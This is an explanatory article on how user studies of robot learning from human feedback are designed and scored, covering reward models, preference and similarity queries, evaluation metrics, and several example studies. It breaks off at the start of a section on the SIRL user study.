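# How user studies of robot learning from human feedback are designed and analysed

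## How robots learn from people's answers, and why people must be tested

Robot learning from human feedback is a family of methods in which people's judgements of a robot's behaviour shape what the robot does next. An engineer can specify in advance how a factory arm should weld a seam, but it is harder to specify how a household robot should behave, because its users want different things and often can't state what they want as a formula. Researchers therefore show people some of the robot's possible movements, ask questions about them, and fit a mathematical model of each person's wishes to the answers. The same approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way of fitting large AI models to human preferences, as Bıyık notes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*.

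In a user study, real people answer the questions, the robot learns from their answers, and researchers measure whether it learned what those people meant.

### A mug, a laptop and two features

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a mug of coffee across a table with an open laptop on it. People disagree about the right path, and one person can want different paths on different days, as Bobu, Liu and colleagues point out in *SIRL* (2023). A favourite mug should travel low so that it doesn't break if it slips. More clearance is safer when steam from a hot meal interferes with the robot's cameras. A full cup should stay far from the laptop, but a single espresso can pass close to it, which leaves the rest of the table free.

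One crossing of the table is a trajectory, a recorded or simulated movement of the robot stored as a sequence of snapshots called states. For the simulated arm that Bobu and colleagues used, a trajectory has 21 states, each with 97 numbers for the positions and rotations of the joints and objects, or 2,037 numbers in total. A person watching the mug attends instead to a few aspects of the movement, such as the mug's height above the table and its distance from the laptop. A measurable aspect of this kind is called a feature.

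A reward function turns a trajectory into a single score, meant to be higher for trajectories a person likes better. Its simplest common form is a weighted sum:

R(trajectory) = w · Φ(trajectory)

Here Φ(trajectory) is the list of feature values, w is a list of weights, one per feature, and the dot means to multiply each value by its weight and add up the results. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, and Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use this form, computing each feature at every state and adding up the values along the trajectory. When trajectories are of equal length, an average works as well as a sum and is easier to read, so the example below uses averages, in decimetres.

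Trajectory A carries the mug 1 dm above the table and 4 dm from the laptop. Trajectory B carries it 3 dm above the table and 3 dm from the laptop. Someone carrying a favourite mug might have a weight of −0.25 on height (lower is better) and 0.5 on distance from the laptop (farther is better). A then scores −0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1.75, and B scores −0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.75. Other people, with other weights, score the same two movements differently:

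| Person | Weight on height | Weight on distance from laptop | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of a favourite mug | −0.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Cook in a steamy kitchen | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| Espresso drinker | −0.25 | −0.5 | −2.25 | −2.25 |

The owner prefers A, the cook prefers B, and the espresso drinker is indifferent. Only comparisons between scores matter, so a negative score has no meaning by itself. The robot starts without the weights and has to infer them from what people do or say.

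This works only if height and distance are the right things to measure. If the owner also hates to see the mug tilt, a robot with only those two features cannot represent this. It will fit the owner's choices using height and distance alone, and it will get both weights wrong. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) includes tests of this situation. Ten simulated teachers taught a real arm to stay near a table, avoid a laptop or keep a cup upright, and in some conditions the robot lacked the feature the task depended on.

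A robot's representation is the set of quantities it computes from its raw input and uses to judge or choose behaviour. Engineers can write it by hand, as in the mug example, or train a neural network to produce an embedding, a short list of numbers for each trajectory that need not correspond to anything a person could name. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue that it is unrealistic to list in advance every feature that may matter to people, and that a network, which needs no such list, can learn coincidental patterns in its training data. If every training trajectory that kept clear of the laptop also happened to end on the left of the table, the network could learn to value the left. They call for representations aligned with people's own, which in their formal definition means roughly that a simple transformation of the robot's quantities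 recovers the human's.

### What people can tell a robot

Researchers have tried many ways for people to teach robots. In a demonstration, the person performs the task by guiding the robot's arm by hand or steering it remotely. In a correction, the person changes a movement the robot is already making; the arm in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) learned to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop after four corrective pushes. In a preference query, the person chooses the trajectory they prefer from two or more. In a similarity query, which Bobu and colleagues introduced for robot trajectories, the person picks the two most alike out of three. In a rating, the person grades one trajectory, for example as bad, good or very good. The person can also use language to say what should change ("keep it lower"), and this can serve the purpose of several of the other methods at once.

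Asking people questions is useful because they are bad at demonstrating what a robot should do. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, attributes this to the difficulty of remote control, the number of joints a person has to manage, and the limits of human attention. Picking the better of two movements doesn't require skill at controlling the robot. Merker and colleagues compared workload scores from 12 people who answered preference queries with those from 12 others who had physically guided the arm in an earlier study. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the queries and 31.7 for the guiding. Overall workload was also lower for the queries, 17.4 against 24.2, but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.205). The evidence supports the claim that queries are less physically tiring, but leaves open whether they take less mental effort.

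A preference query yields little information. A choice between two trajectories carries at most one bit, whereas a demonstration records what the person did at every moment.

### From a choice to a reward

To learn from choices, the robot needs a model of how a person with given weights would choose. Almost all the work described here uses the Bradley-Terry rule, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives the probability that a person picks trajectory A over trajectory B:

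P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, since adding the same amount to both leaves the probability unchanged. For the owner of the favourite mug, the difference is 1, so the probability of picking the higher-reward trajectory is 0.73, and the owner should pick the other one about one time in four. The cook, who favours B by 0.75, picks B with probability 0.68. The espresso drinker is equally likely to pick either trajectory. A difference of 3 would give a probability of 0.95. Under this rule, people's choices are partly random and they err most often when the rewards are close, which is plausible enough for honest mistakes.

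Researchers can multiply the rewards by a number to represent how noisy a person's answers are. A multiplier of 0 makes every answer random, and a multiplier of 3 raises the owner's probability from 0.73 to 0.95.

The robot learns by applying the rule in reverse, using a person's answers to infer their preferences. Suppose its program considers only two possibilities, that it is serving the owner or the cook, and gives each a probability of one half. The person picks A. An owner would do so with probability 0.73 and a cook with probability 0.32, so by Bayes' rule the probability of "owner" rises to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.32), or about 0.70. A second such answer raises it to 0.84. A real system updates probabilities in the same way but considers thousands of candidate weight lists, and it may choose each new query based on how much information it expects to gain. When the reward function is a neural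 network, as in Bobu and colleagues' work, the training program adjusts the network until the Bradley-Terry probabilities fit the recorded answers.

This calculation multiplies the answers together as if each depended only on the two trajectories on the screen and on one fixed set of weights. Bıyık and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. It fails if a person is bored by the fortieth query or has changed her mind since the tenth.

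### Simulated users, and what they leave out

Most papers in this field first test their method on a simulated user, a program that answers queries using a reward function or a set of features fixed by the researchers. For a similarity query, the simulated user of Bobu and colleagues computes four features for each of the three trajectories and picks the two trajectories that are closest together. For a preference query, it computes the true reward of both options and picks the one with the higher reward. Bıyık and colleagues' simulated users sometimes pick the option with the lower reward, because they choose randomly, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry rule.

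With simulated answers, researchers know the correct reward exactly because they wrote it, so they can measure how close the learned reward comes. Simulated answers also cost almost nothing, and a method that fails in simulation is hardly worth testing with people. Merker and colleagues compared ten methods in simulation, across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features with five repetitions of each, but compared only four conditions with people. Bıyık and colleagues ran many of their simulations 100 times, each time with a new random reward function, and then recruited 12 to 15 people per study.

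But when a simulated user answers by the Bradley-Terry rule and the program learns by the same rule, the program's assumptions about how people answer are true by construction. Success shows that the algorithm can recover weights when its assumptions hold, but not that they hold for people. They may fail in several ways.

People can misperceive what a robot does. In Bobu and colleagues' study, some participants judged the same trajectories differently depending on the viewing angle, since a flat screen hides depth. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, a position paper by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, describes how people tire and get frustrated, and how their way of teaching shifts as the robot's behaviour shifts. Their preferences can also change over time, and they may care about something nobody listed, like the tilt of the mug or the noise of the motors. Tests with a simulated user can't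 reveal these unlisted concerns.

How much does this matter in practice? Two of the studies allow a comparison, and they point in opposite directions.

Bobu and colleagues found that similarity queries helped real people teach a robot, but the effect was much smaller than in simulation. The user study should have been easier than the simulation, if anything, because it used two features instead of four, and its ten participants gave 1,000 similarity answers in total, as many as the largest simulated data set. The researchers attributed the smaller effect partly to the difficulty of reading robot movements on a screen. Some participants also struggled to weigh one feature against the other when both changed at once.

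Merker and colleagues found that explanations helped people more than simulation had suggested. Before each set of queries, they added a sentence that named the feature the robot was unsure about and asked the person to focus on it. In simulation this brought little or no lasting gain, and when they added it to the standard method, learning levelled off below what the same method achieved without it. With 12 participants, the explanations clearly improved the learned reward (F(1,11) = 71.92, p < 0.001). This is probably because the simulated user already attends to every feature equally well, so directing it to one feature mostly throws information away. People can't attend to everything, and one participant said that "getting a cue about which feature to attend to is helpful". Some of the gap may also come from timing, because the study stopped at ten queries per task and some versions with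 explanations did well early in simulation before they declined.

So simulation can make a method look better or worse than it is, and a researcher who had relied on it alone might have dropped a useful idea. Baraka and colleagues judge that simulated teachers are still far from capturing human behaviour accurately. They make "Treat humans as humans, not oracles" their first recommendation to the field.

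### The stages of a study

There is no standard protocol for these studies. Baraka and colleagues note that evaluations differ in whether they use experts or novices and whether they take place in laboratories or online, and that the field lacks common measures and benchmarks. Still, typical studies go through much the same stages.

Before participants see a robot, an ethics board reviews the plan, the researchers recruit participants, and each participant gives consent. The researchers then introduce the task and the interface. In Bobu and colleagues' study, this meant describing the two features, height and distance from the laptop, and giving examples of preferences someone might have, without yet pushing the participant towards any of them. Participants then practise on a few queries whose answers nobody records, so that early mistakes with the buttons don't end up in the data. Bıyık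 and colleagues gave participants time to get used to steering a real robot arm from a keyboard.

Each of Bobu and colleagues' participants then answered 100 similarity queries. Next, each received a scenario with a definite preference built in (for example, there is smoke in the kitchen, so the robot should stay high above the table), practised again, and answered 100 preference queries. Merker and colleagues asked for far fewer answers at a time but had every participant try all four conditions, with two tasks per condition and ten queries per task, for a total of 80 choices per person.

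Training may happen after the participant finishes answering or while they are still answering. Bobu and colleagues pooled the similarity answers of all ten people to train one shared embedding, then trained a separate reward function on each person's preferences. Merker and colleagues updated the robot's estimate after each answer, so later queries depended on earlier answers.

Researchers need to evaluate the robot against something it hasn't already learned from. Bobu and colleagues set aside 30% of each person's preference answers and checked how many of those the learned reward function predicted. Merker and colleagues had told participants which four objectives to pursue, so the researchers could score the learned reward against a known target. Bıyık and colleagues asked participants to judge three trajectories for each method, which the real arm performed in a scene that differed from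 the training scene.

The questionnaire comes last. Merker and colleagues had participants rate six statements on a seven-point scale after each task, fill in a workload form after each condition, and rank the four conditions at the end. Bıyık and colleagues asked for ratings, two direct comparisons and free comments.

The comments in that study revealed problems that a simulated user would not have reported. The 15 participants trained the arm once with five demonstrations alone and once with one demonstration and 15 preference queries. They judged that the second robot did the task better, and they would rather use that system again. Yet they did not rate it significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), although many had struggled to steer the arm. Several complained that each query took about 45 seconds to appear, and one found the queries tricky to understand.

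## Deciding what the study must show and what counts as the right answer

In that study, "our method is better" was true in one sense and unproven in another. Researchers therefore need to decide which sense they mean before they recruit anyone. User studies of robot learning mostly make one or more of these claims:

- The robot predicts people's answers better.
- The robot behaves more as people want.
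- Teaching the robot is easier.
- The robot's representation is closer to people's own.

A robot can succeed on any one of these and fail on the rest, so each claim needs its own measure. Several of the measures require researchers to know the right answer, which they always do for a simulated user but usually don't for a person.

### Predicting people's answers

To compute held-out preference accuracy, researchers keep some of a person's answers out of training and count how often the learned reward function gives the higher score to the option the person chose. If it does so for 24 of 30 answers, the accuracy is 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The measure works for any preference because researchers don't need to know the person's true reward function.

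Accuracy is a coarse measure when there are few test answers. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), ten people taught a robot a kind of mini golf. Each person gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot knew neither the scores nor where the targets were. It asked each person 15 questions for each of three learning methods, plus five random questions for testing, so one person's accuracy could only be a multiple of 20%. The proposed method averaged 74%, and the two alternatives averaged 62% each.

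Of those two alternatives, one scored a shot by a weighted sum of its speed and angle, and the other used a more flexible reward function but picked its questions at random. People rated the best shot the robot had learned 3.4 out of 9 with the weighted sum and 5.1 with the flexible function. With ten people the gap is only suggestive, but there is a clear reason for it. A weighted sum is always highest at an extreme speed and an extreme angle, so the robot can never aim for a target in the middle, even if it ranks many other pairs of shots correctly.

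*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports a starker gap in simulated tasks, where some learned rewards with over 99% accuracy on test pairs still produced poor behaviour. A robot that acts on a learned reward searches for the movement with the highest score, and that movement may be unlike any in the test pairs. High accuracy is therefore good evidence that the robot can predict answers to similar questions, but weaker evidence that it will behave well.

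### Comparing the learned reward with a reference

Researchers can measure more if they know the reward function a person is supposed to have, which I will call the reference. Take the owner of the favourite mug, whose weights are −0.25 on height and 0.5 on distance from the laptop. Suppose the robot has learned to avoid the laptop but has learned nothing about height, so its weights are 0 and 0.5. Here are four trajectories, two of them new:

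| Trajectory | Height (dm) | Distance from laptop (dm) | Reference score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| D | 1 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

The robot ranks five of the six possible pairs as the owner would but reverses B and D. If the owner never makes a mistake, the robot's preference accuracy on these pairs is 83%.

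Reward correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two columns of scores:

r = Σ(reference − mean reference)(learned − mean learned) / √[Σ(reference − mean reference)² × Σ(learned − mean learned)²]

The correlation is 1 when the scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Here it is high, at 0.95, even though the robot has missed one of the owner's two concerns, because distance accounts for most of the variation in these four trajectories. Adding trajectories that differ only in height would lower the correlation, so a reported value means little unless the researchers also say which trajectories or feature values they used.

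A related measure compares the weights themselves. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as the expected cosine similarity between the learned and reference weights, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The mug robot's alignment is 0.89, but this depends on the units. If height is measured in centimetres and distance is left in decimetres, the same robot's alignment is 0.999. The reward correlation stays at 0.95 because the scores haven't changed.

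Other measures concern only what the robot would choose to do. Dennler and colleagues define regret as the reference reward of the best possible trajectory minus that of the trajectory the robot ranks highest. The mug robot picks A, which is also the owner's favourite, so its regret is zero. To calculate normalised reward, Merker and colleagues average the reference rewards of the robot's top-ranked trajectories and divide by the range of reference rewards in the test set. In simulation, they averaged the top 20 of about 10,000 trajectories. Averaging the mug robot's top two, A and B, gives 1.25, and dividing by the range of 1.75 gives 0.71. Using only A would give a perfect score of 1.

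The same robot therefore has an accuracy of 83%, a correlation of 0.95, an alignment of 0.89, a normalised reward of 0.71 or 1, and a regret of 0. All of these are correct, but researchers who choose among them after seeing the results can choose the most flattering.

Real studies show the same kind of disagreement. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), 101 online participants taught a simulated robot to arrange a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate, while a second, simulated teacher also taught it out of their sight. In some conditions the robot showed participants part of what it had already learned. Its final alignment was higher when it chose what to show by considering what the participant was likely to have missed than when it ignored this (p = 0.018), but the regret that participants removed in their own turns barely differed between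 those two conditions (p = 0.476). Part of the discrepancy may arise because final alignment also reflects what the robot learned in the other teacher's turns.

### Ratings, workload and representation

The most direct way to find out whether a robot behaves as people want is to show them the behaviour and ask. The study that ended the previous section, first reported by Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, did this by having participants rate statements such as "The robot did what I wanted". Testing in a new scene mattered because many of the robots trained on demonstrations alone did not even reach for the goal. The researchers found that several had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. In one test scene the obstacle was closer to the robot than it had been in training, so the penalty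 for approaching it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

People can rate a robot's behaviour only if the study shows it to them. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), participants described in writing how a robot should move through indoor scenes, then rated the rules the system extracted and its explanations of them. The robot did not carry out those preferences during the study. Such ratings can support a claim that the system correctly interpreted what people wrote, but they provide little evidence about whether people would like the resulting movement.

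To test the claim that teaching is easier, most researchers use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a form on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Many also write their own questionnaire statement about ease. Scores are comparable only within a study, because researchers put the form on different scales. Some use only five points, far fewer than Merker and colleagues used.

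Feature prediction error is the usual measure for the claim about representation. Bobu and colleagues stop updating the trained embedding and fit a linear model that predicts known features, such as height above the table, from the embedding's numbers. They fit the model on 80% of the trajectories and compute its mean squared error on the rest. Suppose three test trajectories have heights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model predicts 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The error is (0.01 + 0 + 0.04) / 3, or about 0.017. Predicting the average height every time would give an error of 0.082. A low error means that the features on the researchers' list are easy to recover from the embedding, but it doesn't show that the embedding matches what a person has in mind.

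### Instructed preferences and people's own

Reward correlation, alignment, regret and normalised reward all need a reference, and the simplest way to get one is to tell participants what to want. Merker and colleagues told theirs to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the human, and showed them three trajectories chosen under the reference reward. In the table-setting study, each task displayed a picture of the correct arrangement. A picture leaves less room for interpretation than words do, but this one specified only where each object belonged. The reference weights also include how bad a misplaced fork is compared with a misplaced cup, which the picture didn't show.

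When participants are told which preference to teach, they all pursue the same target and the researchers can score the result exactly. But the score then depends on whether the participant understands the instruction, remembers it and applies it to each query, and on whether the robot learns from the answers, so a low score doesn't show which of these failed. A high score shows that people can convey a preference they were given, in terms the researchers chose. The study doesn't test whether the robot could handle a preference that nobody anticipated.

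A study of participants' own preferences is closer to how people would use a robot. In *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), participants taught a robot their preferences by comparing pairs of movements, then watched the best trajectory it had learned and judged whether it matched what they had wanted. Dennler and colleagues had people teach one robot how to hand them an object and another how to make expressive gestures. They could compute alignment and regret for their simulated users but not for these people, because nobody knew the participants' reward functions, which may not have been weighted sums. The remaining measures are what participants choose later and what they say about the result. Both are imperfect, since people change their minds and may be generous to a robot they have just spent half an hour training.

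*Residual Reward Models* (2025) gives a reason not to assume that people share the researchers' reference reward. Five volunteers compared short clips of robot behaviour, and for some kinds of pair most of them preferred the clip with the *lower* reference score, because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy. The interface also displayed each clip's reference score as a tiebreaker for ambiguous pairs, so some answers may have come from the reference itself. Agreement between the volunteers and the reference would then prove little.

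Some designs sit in between. The mini-golf players chose their own target scores but declared them before training, so the researchers could have checked the final shot against those scores as well as asking for a rating. That works when a preference is simple enough to write down, but this is also when a robot has least need to learn it from queries. Bobu and colleagues assigned scenarios but scored the robot on each participant's own answers, so someone who read a scenario in an unusual way still counted as right. They concede, however, that by explaining the features and contexts they had almost "engineered" how participants thought about the task.

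An instructed preference seems reasonable for comparing two ways of choosing queries, because it removes differences between people that are unrelated to the method. It isn't enough to support a claim that a robot gives people what they want.

### The CRED study

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used an instructed preference to compare three ways of choosing queries. The paper's own method, counterfactual reasoning and environment design, samples different weight lists that might be the person's, works out the best trajectory for each, and looks for the pair whose comparison would be most informative. It also alters the scene, by moving objects on a table or changing the surface of a road, to find a setting where the candidates differ more. One baseline uses random movements in randomly altered scenes. The other acts on the average of the robot's current beliefs about the weights,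 with some random exploration.

The researchers recruited 25 people from a university campus, aged 20 to 39. Each tried all three methods in random order on two simulated tasks, with six queries per task. They saw each trajectory as arrows drawn over the scene. In the tabletop task, the instruction was to avoid passing over electronics. In the navigation task, it was to avoid crossing asphalt roads, and participants were also told that the robot could cross grass but might use more energy doing so.

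To score the learned rewards, Tung and colleagues computed reward correlation over a grid of feature values. They also gave participants the NASA-TLX and one statement about how easy it was to choose, rated from 1 to 7. The table gives medians:

| Measure | CRED | Random movements, random scenes | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correlation, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Reward correlation, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
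| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

After Holm correction for multiple tests, CRED did significantly better in every comparison except one. On the tabletop task, its reward correlation was 0.97 and that of the random-movement baseline was 0.75, but the difference was not significant. That is surprising, because the correlations for the middle half of participants spanned only 0.01 under CRED and 0.08 under the baseline. Tung and colleagues mention a few outliers under both methods and suggest that some participants may not have followed the instructions.

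A few outliers could be enough to keep the result from being significant. The study used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks participants' differences between conditions by size, so large reversals count heavily. If four of the 25 participants did better with random movements, and their differences were the four largest, p would be about 0.07 even before correction. But the data can't show whether a participant ignored the instruction or the robot misread their answers, which is the main weakness of any instructed design.

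The reference weights were also more exact than the instruction. In the tabletop task they were −2.0 for passing over electronics, −1.0 for trajectory length, and −0.1 each for fruit and accessories, although the stated goal covered only electronics. In the navigation task they were −5.0 for asphalt, −2.0 for grass, −1.0 for path length, and −0.1 each for paved surfaces and concrete. Participants could not have worked out from the instruction that the penalty for grass was two-fifths of the penalty for asphalt.

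If a participant took the instruction literally and cared only about electronics, and the robot learned this perfectly, the cosine similarity between the participant's weights and the reference would be 0.89. For a participant who cared only about asphalt, it would be 0.91. These would also be the reward correlations if every feature varied independently and equally widely on the grid, so a robot that learned perfectly from a participant who followed the instruction exactly would still score below 1. CRED's tabletop median was higher than 0.89, perhaps because people like short paths without being told to, or because length varied less on the grid than the other features.

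None of this obviously favours CRED over the baselines, since the study scored all three against the same reference. The comparison between methods is therefore more trustworthy than the absolute values. A correlation of 0.78 in navigation could mean that the robot learned imperfectly, or that participants understood the task slightly differently from the researchers.

The study gives good evidence that CRED recovers a reference reward from very few answers, especially in navigation, and that people find its queries easier. It gives only indirect evidence that people would prefer the resulting behaviour. The researchers ran the learned rewards on physical robots but report no participant ratings of the robots' behaviour.

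### Faster learning that people did not notice

CRED improved both the learned reward and the reported experience, but studies should measure both because one often improves without the other. Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, asked 30 people to teach Pepper, a humanoid robot, to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Half of them rated each attempt from one to five stars. The other half watched two attempts and chose the better one. Success at this task is objective, because the ball either lands in the cup or doesn't. Teaching ended after five hits in a row or 80 attempts.

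| Measure (average) | Star ratings | Choosing between two | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts until first hit | 36.0 | 18.9 | < 0.01 |
| Share of attempts that hit | 0.18 | 0.30 | < 0.05 |
| Perceived task success (1–5) | 4.18 | 3.73 | 0.14 |
| Workload (1–5) | 1.91 | 2.06 | 0.70 |

When people taught the robot by choosing between two attempts, it needed roughly half as many attempts to get its first hit. Yet scores did not differ significantly on any of the questionnaires, including those on satisfaction, usability and how competent the robot seemed. If anything, people whose robots learned faster rated the robot's success slightly lower. With 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in experience, so it doesn't show that the two ways of teaching feel the same. But questionnaires alone would not have revealed the large difference in learning.

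Hindemith and colleagues suggest that the ratings were similar because most of the robots eventually learned the skill. The design probably contributed too, because each person used only one kind of feedback and had no slower or faster robot to compare theirs with.

The two groups also used different learning algorithms, which might have explained why the robot learned faster from choices than from star ratings. To test this, the researchers replaced the people with cameras that measured how far the ball passed from the cup, and ran each algorithm 30 times. The advantage disappeared. The algorithm for star ratings now had the higher share of hits, 0.25 against 0.19, and the number of attempts until the first hit did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that the difference came from the people, who were better at comparing attempts than at grading them. The interviews support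 this, because several star raters began by giving high marks to near misses and later kept them for hits, so the same attempt could get different scores at different times. Because the cameras were accurate, the test couldn't rule out that the algorithm for choices simply tolerates human error better.

Merker and colleagues similarly found that starting the robot with better assumptions about what it still needed to learn greatly improved normalised reward (p < 0.001) but did not significantly change workload (p = 0.985).

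Dennler and colleagues describe one way this can happen. A robot that seeks the most informative query tends to show options that are about equally good under its current estimate. As the estimate gets closer to the truth, those options also have rewards near zero by the person's own standard. The person keeps seeing mediocre movements and can't tell that the robot has almost learned what they want.

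## Asking which behaviours are alike

The espresso drinker in the mug example gives trajectories A and B the same score, so if asked which is better, this person would choose at random. But they can easily see that the mug travels 1 dm above the table in one trajectory and 3 dm in the other, and with a different mug that difference might determine which one they prefer.

Similarity questions are meant to capture what people notice in a movement, regardless of the current task. Bobu and colleagues reason that two movements seem alike when they match on every feature that matters to a person, even if the joint angles are very different, and seem different when even one such feature differs. If the reward for one task gives a feature no weight, a robot that learns only from preferences may lose that feature altogether. An embedding trained on similarity answers should keep it, and the robot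 could reuse that embedding for other tasks and people.

In an older approach, people taught features one at a time. For the user study in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), non-experts dragged a robot arm in a simulation to record "feature traces", movements along which a single feature goes steadily from high to low. They practised by recording ten traces for distance from a person. This approach works if someone can name the feature and isolate it in a movement. Bobu and colleagues wanted a method for people who can't break what they care about into separate lessons but can recognise that two movements are alike.

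### Three ways to ask

In the most direct format, people see two trajectories and rate how alike they are, say from 1 to 7. It also depends the most on how people use numbers. To pool the ratings, researchers have to assume that a 5 means the same on the eightieth question as on the first, and that one person's 5 matches another's. If they treat the ratings as distances, they also assume that the step from 2 to 3 is as big as the step from 5 to 6. Some of the people who taught Pepper with star ratings became stricter as the teaching went on, which violates the first assumption. According to *Slagelse summer school lecture 2* (2016), pairwise judgements also lose information through rounding, and they are uninformative when two items are almost identical or have almost nothing in common. A yes-or-no question doesn't solve the problem, since each person has to choose their own threshold for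 "alike".

The other two formats don't use numbers. In one, the person sees a reference trajectory and chooses which of two others is closer to it. In the other, the similarity query of Bobu and colleagues, the person sees three trajectories and picks the two most alike. Both assume only that people can rank differences by size.

| Format | Assumption about numbers | Chance of matching a given answer by guessing | Most information per answer |
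|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a pair from 1 to 7 | They mean the same across questions and people | 1/7 | 2.8 bits |
| Choose which of two is closer to a reference | None | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Pick the two most alike of three | None | 1/3 | 1.6 bits |

Someone who guesses on 100 queries of the last kind will match about 33 known answers, and rarely more than 43. When researchers score an embedding, the chance level depends on whether they score whole answers or the single statements that follow from them. If a person pairs the first and second trajectories, two statements follow: the first is closer to the second than to the third, and the second is closer to the first than to the third. An embedding that places trajectories at random satisfies each statement half the time, but satisfies both only a third of the time. An accuracy of 50% is therefore no better than chance if researchers score single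 statements, but well above chance if they score whole answers.

Bobu and colleagues chose their question format because earlier psychological work had found that people judge similarity better in relative terms than in absolute ones. *Extracting Human Face Similarity Judgments* compares the two approaches for faces and notes that ratings of pairs are more precise, but ranking triplets may be less taxing and so less noisy. Schönmann, Künstle and Wichmann reported in 2022 that asking for the odd one out affects how consistently people answer, how much they agree and what criteria they use. None of the robot studies described here compared formats, so the evidence for picking two of three comes from studies of faces and other stimuli that don't move.

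When researchers turn answers from any of the three formats into distances, they assume that likeness is the same in both directions. Human judgements of likeness need not be, as the lecture slides note, referring to the psychologist Amos Tversky. For example, an ellipse may seem more like a circle than a circle seems like an ellipse.

The wording matters too, because "alike" can mean alike in features or alike in how much a person wants them. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, deliberately took the second meaning. Their user ranks three videos of a robot from best to worst, and the program infers that the middle video is closer to the best one than the worst one is. It then fits an embedding with a version of the Bradley-Terry rule in which distances replace rewards:

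P(j is closer to i than k is) = exp(−d(i, j)) / (exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k)))

Here d is the distance between two videos in the embedding. If j is 1 unit from i and k is 2 units away, the probability is 0.73.

The 2023 experiments used a simulated user. The follow-up, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), built its reward from only 20 real human rankings. Using few rankings saved time, since collecting 200 for a single task on a physical robot took about a day. But rankings lack the advantage that similarity questions were supposed to offer. The espresso drinker would rank A and B equally, so the rankings wouldn't teach the robot to distinguish high paths from low ones, and it might have to start again when the person switched to a favourite mug.

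### From answers to an embedding

Bobu and colleagues' method, similarity-based implicit representation learning (SIRL), uses a neural network to reduce the 2,037 numbers that describe a trajectory of the simulated arm to six. Those six numbers are the trajectory's position in the embedding, and training should place trajectories that people call alike close together.

The training program measures its errors with the triplet loss. This takes an anchor trajectory, a positive one that should be near the anchor, and a negative one that should be farther away:

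loss(anchor, positive, negative) = max(d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + margin, 0)

In this formula d is the *squared* distance between two positions. The loss is zero when the negative's squared distance from the anchor exceeds the positive's by at least the margin. A similarity query has no anchor, because the person picks a pair. The program therefore computes the loss once with each member of the pair as the anchor and adds the two results.

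Suppose an embedding has two dimensions and currently places three trajectories at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), with a margin of 1. The squared distances are 1 between the first and second, 4 between the first and third, and 5 between the second and third. If the person pairs the first and third, the term with the first as anchor is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. With the third as anchor it is 4 − 5 + 1 = 0. The three possible answers give:

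| The person pairs | First term | Second term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First and third | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Second and third | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The first answer agrees with the embedding by a large enough distance that it changes nothing. After the second answer, training would pull the first and third trajectories together and push the first and second apart. If the program could move the points directly, one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 would put them at (−0.2, 0.4), (1.2, 0) and (0, 1.6). The squared distance between the first and third would fall from 4 to 1.48, the squared distance between the first and second would rise from 1 to 2.12, and the loss would fall from 4 to 0.36.

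In reality the program can adjust only the network's weights, and each adjustment also shifts every other trajectory, so a few hundred answers can affect thousands of trajectories nobody was asked about. The margin prevents a useless solution in which the network puts every trajectory in the same spot, because all distances would then be zero and each answer would add 2 to the loss. A weakness of the loss is that the answers that disagree most with the embedding change it most. If someone paired the second and third trajectories by mistake, that answer would change the embedding more than either of the other answers would.

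After this training, Bobu and colleagues freeze the embedding and train a second network on top of it, using a person's preference answers and the Bradley-Terry rule.

In simulation, the method needed a lot of data. Rewards built on the arm's embedding did no better than random with 100 similarity answers, but beat every alternative with 1,000. The researchers were surprised that embeddings trained on the same number of simulated answers to preference queries were often worse than those of an untrained network with random weights. A random network scrambles its input but keeps enough information for a second network to learn from, and it can't have picked up coincidental patterns from earlier tasks. This made it the strongest realistic competitor, so Bobu and colleagues used it as the baseline for their user study.

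### The SIRL user study

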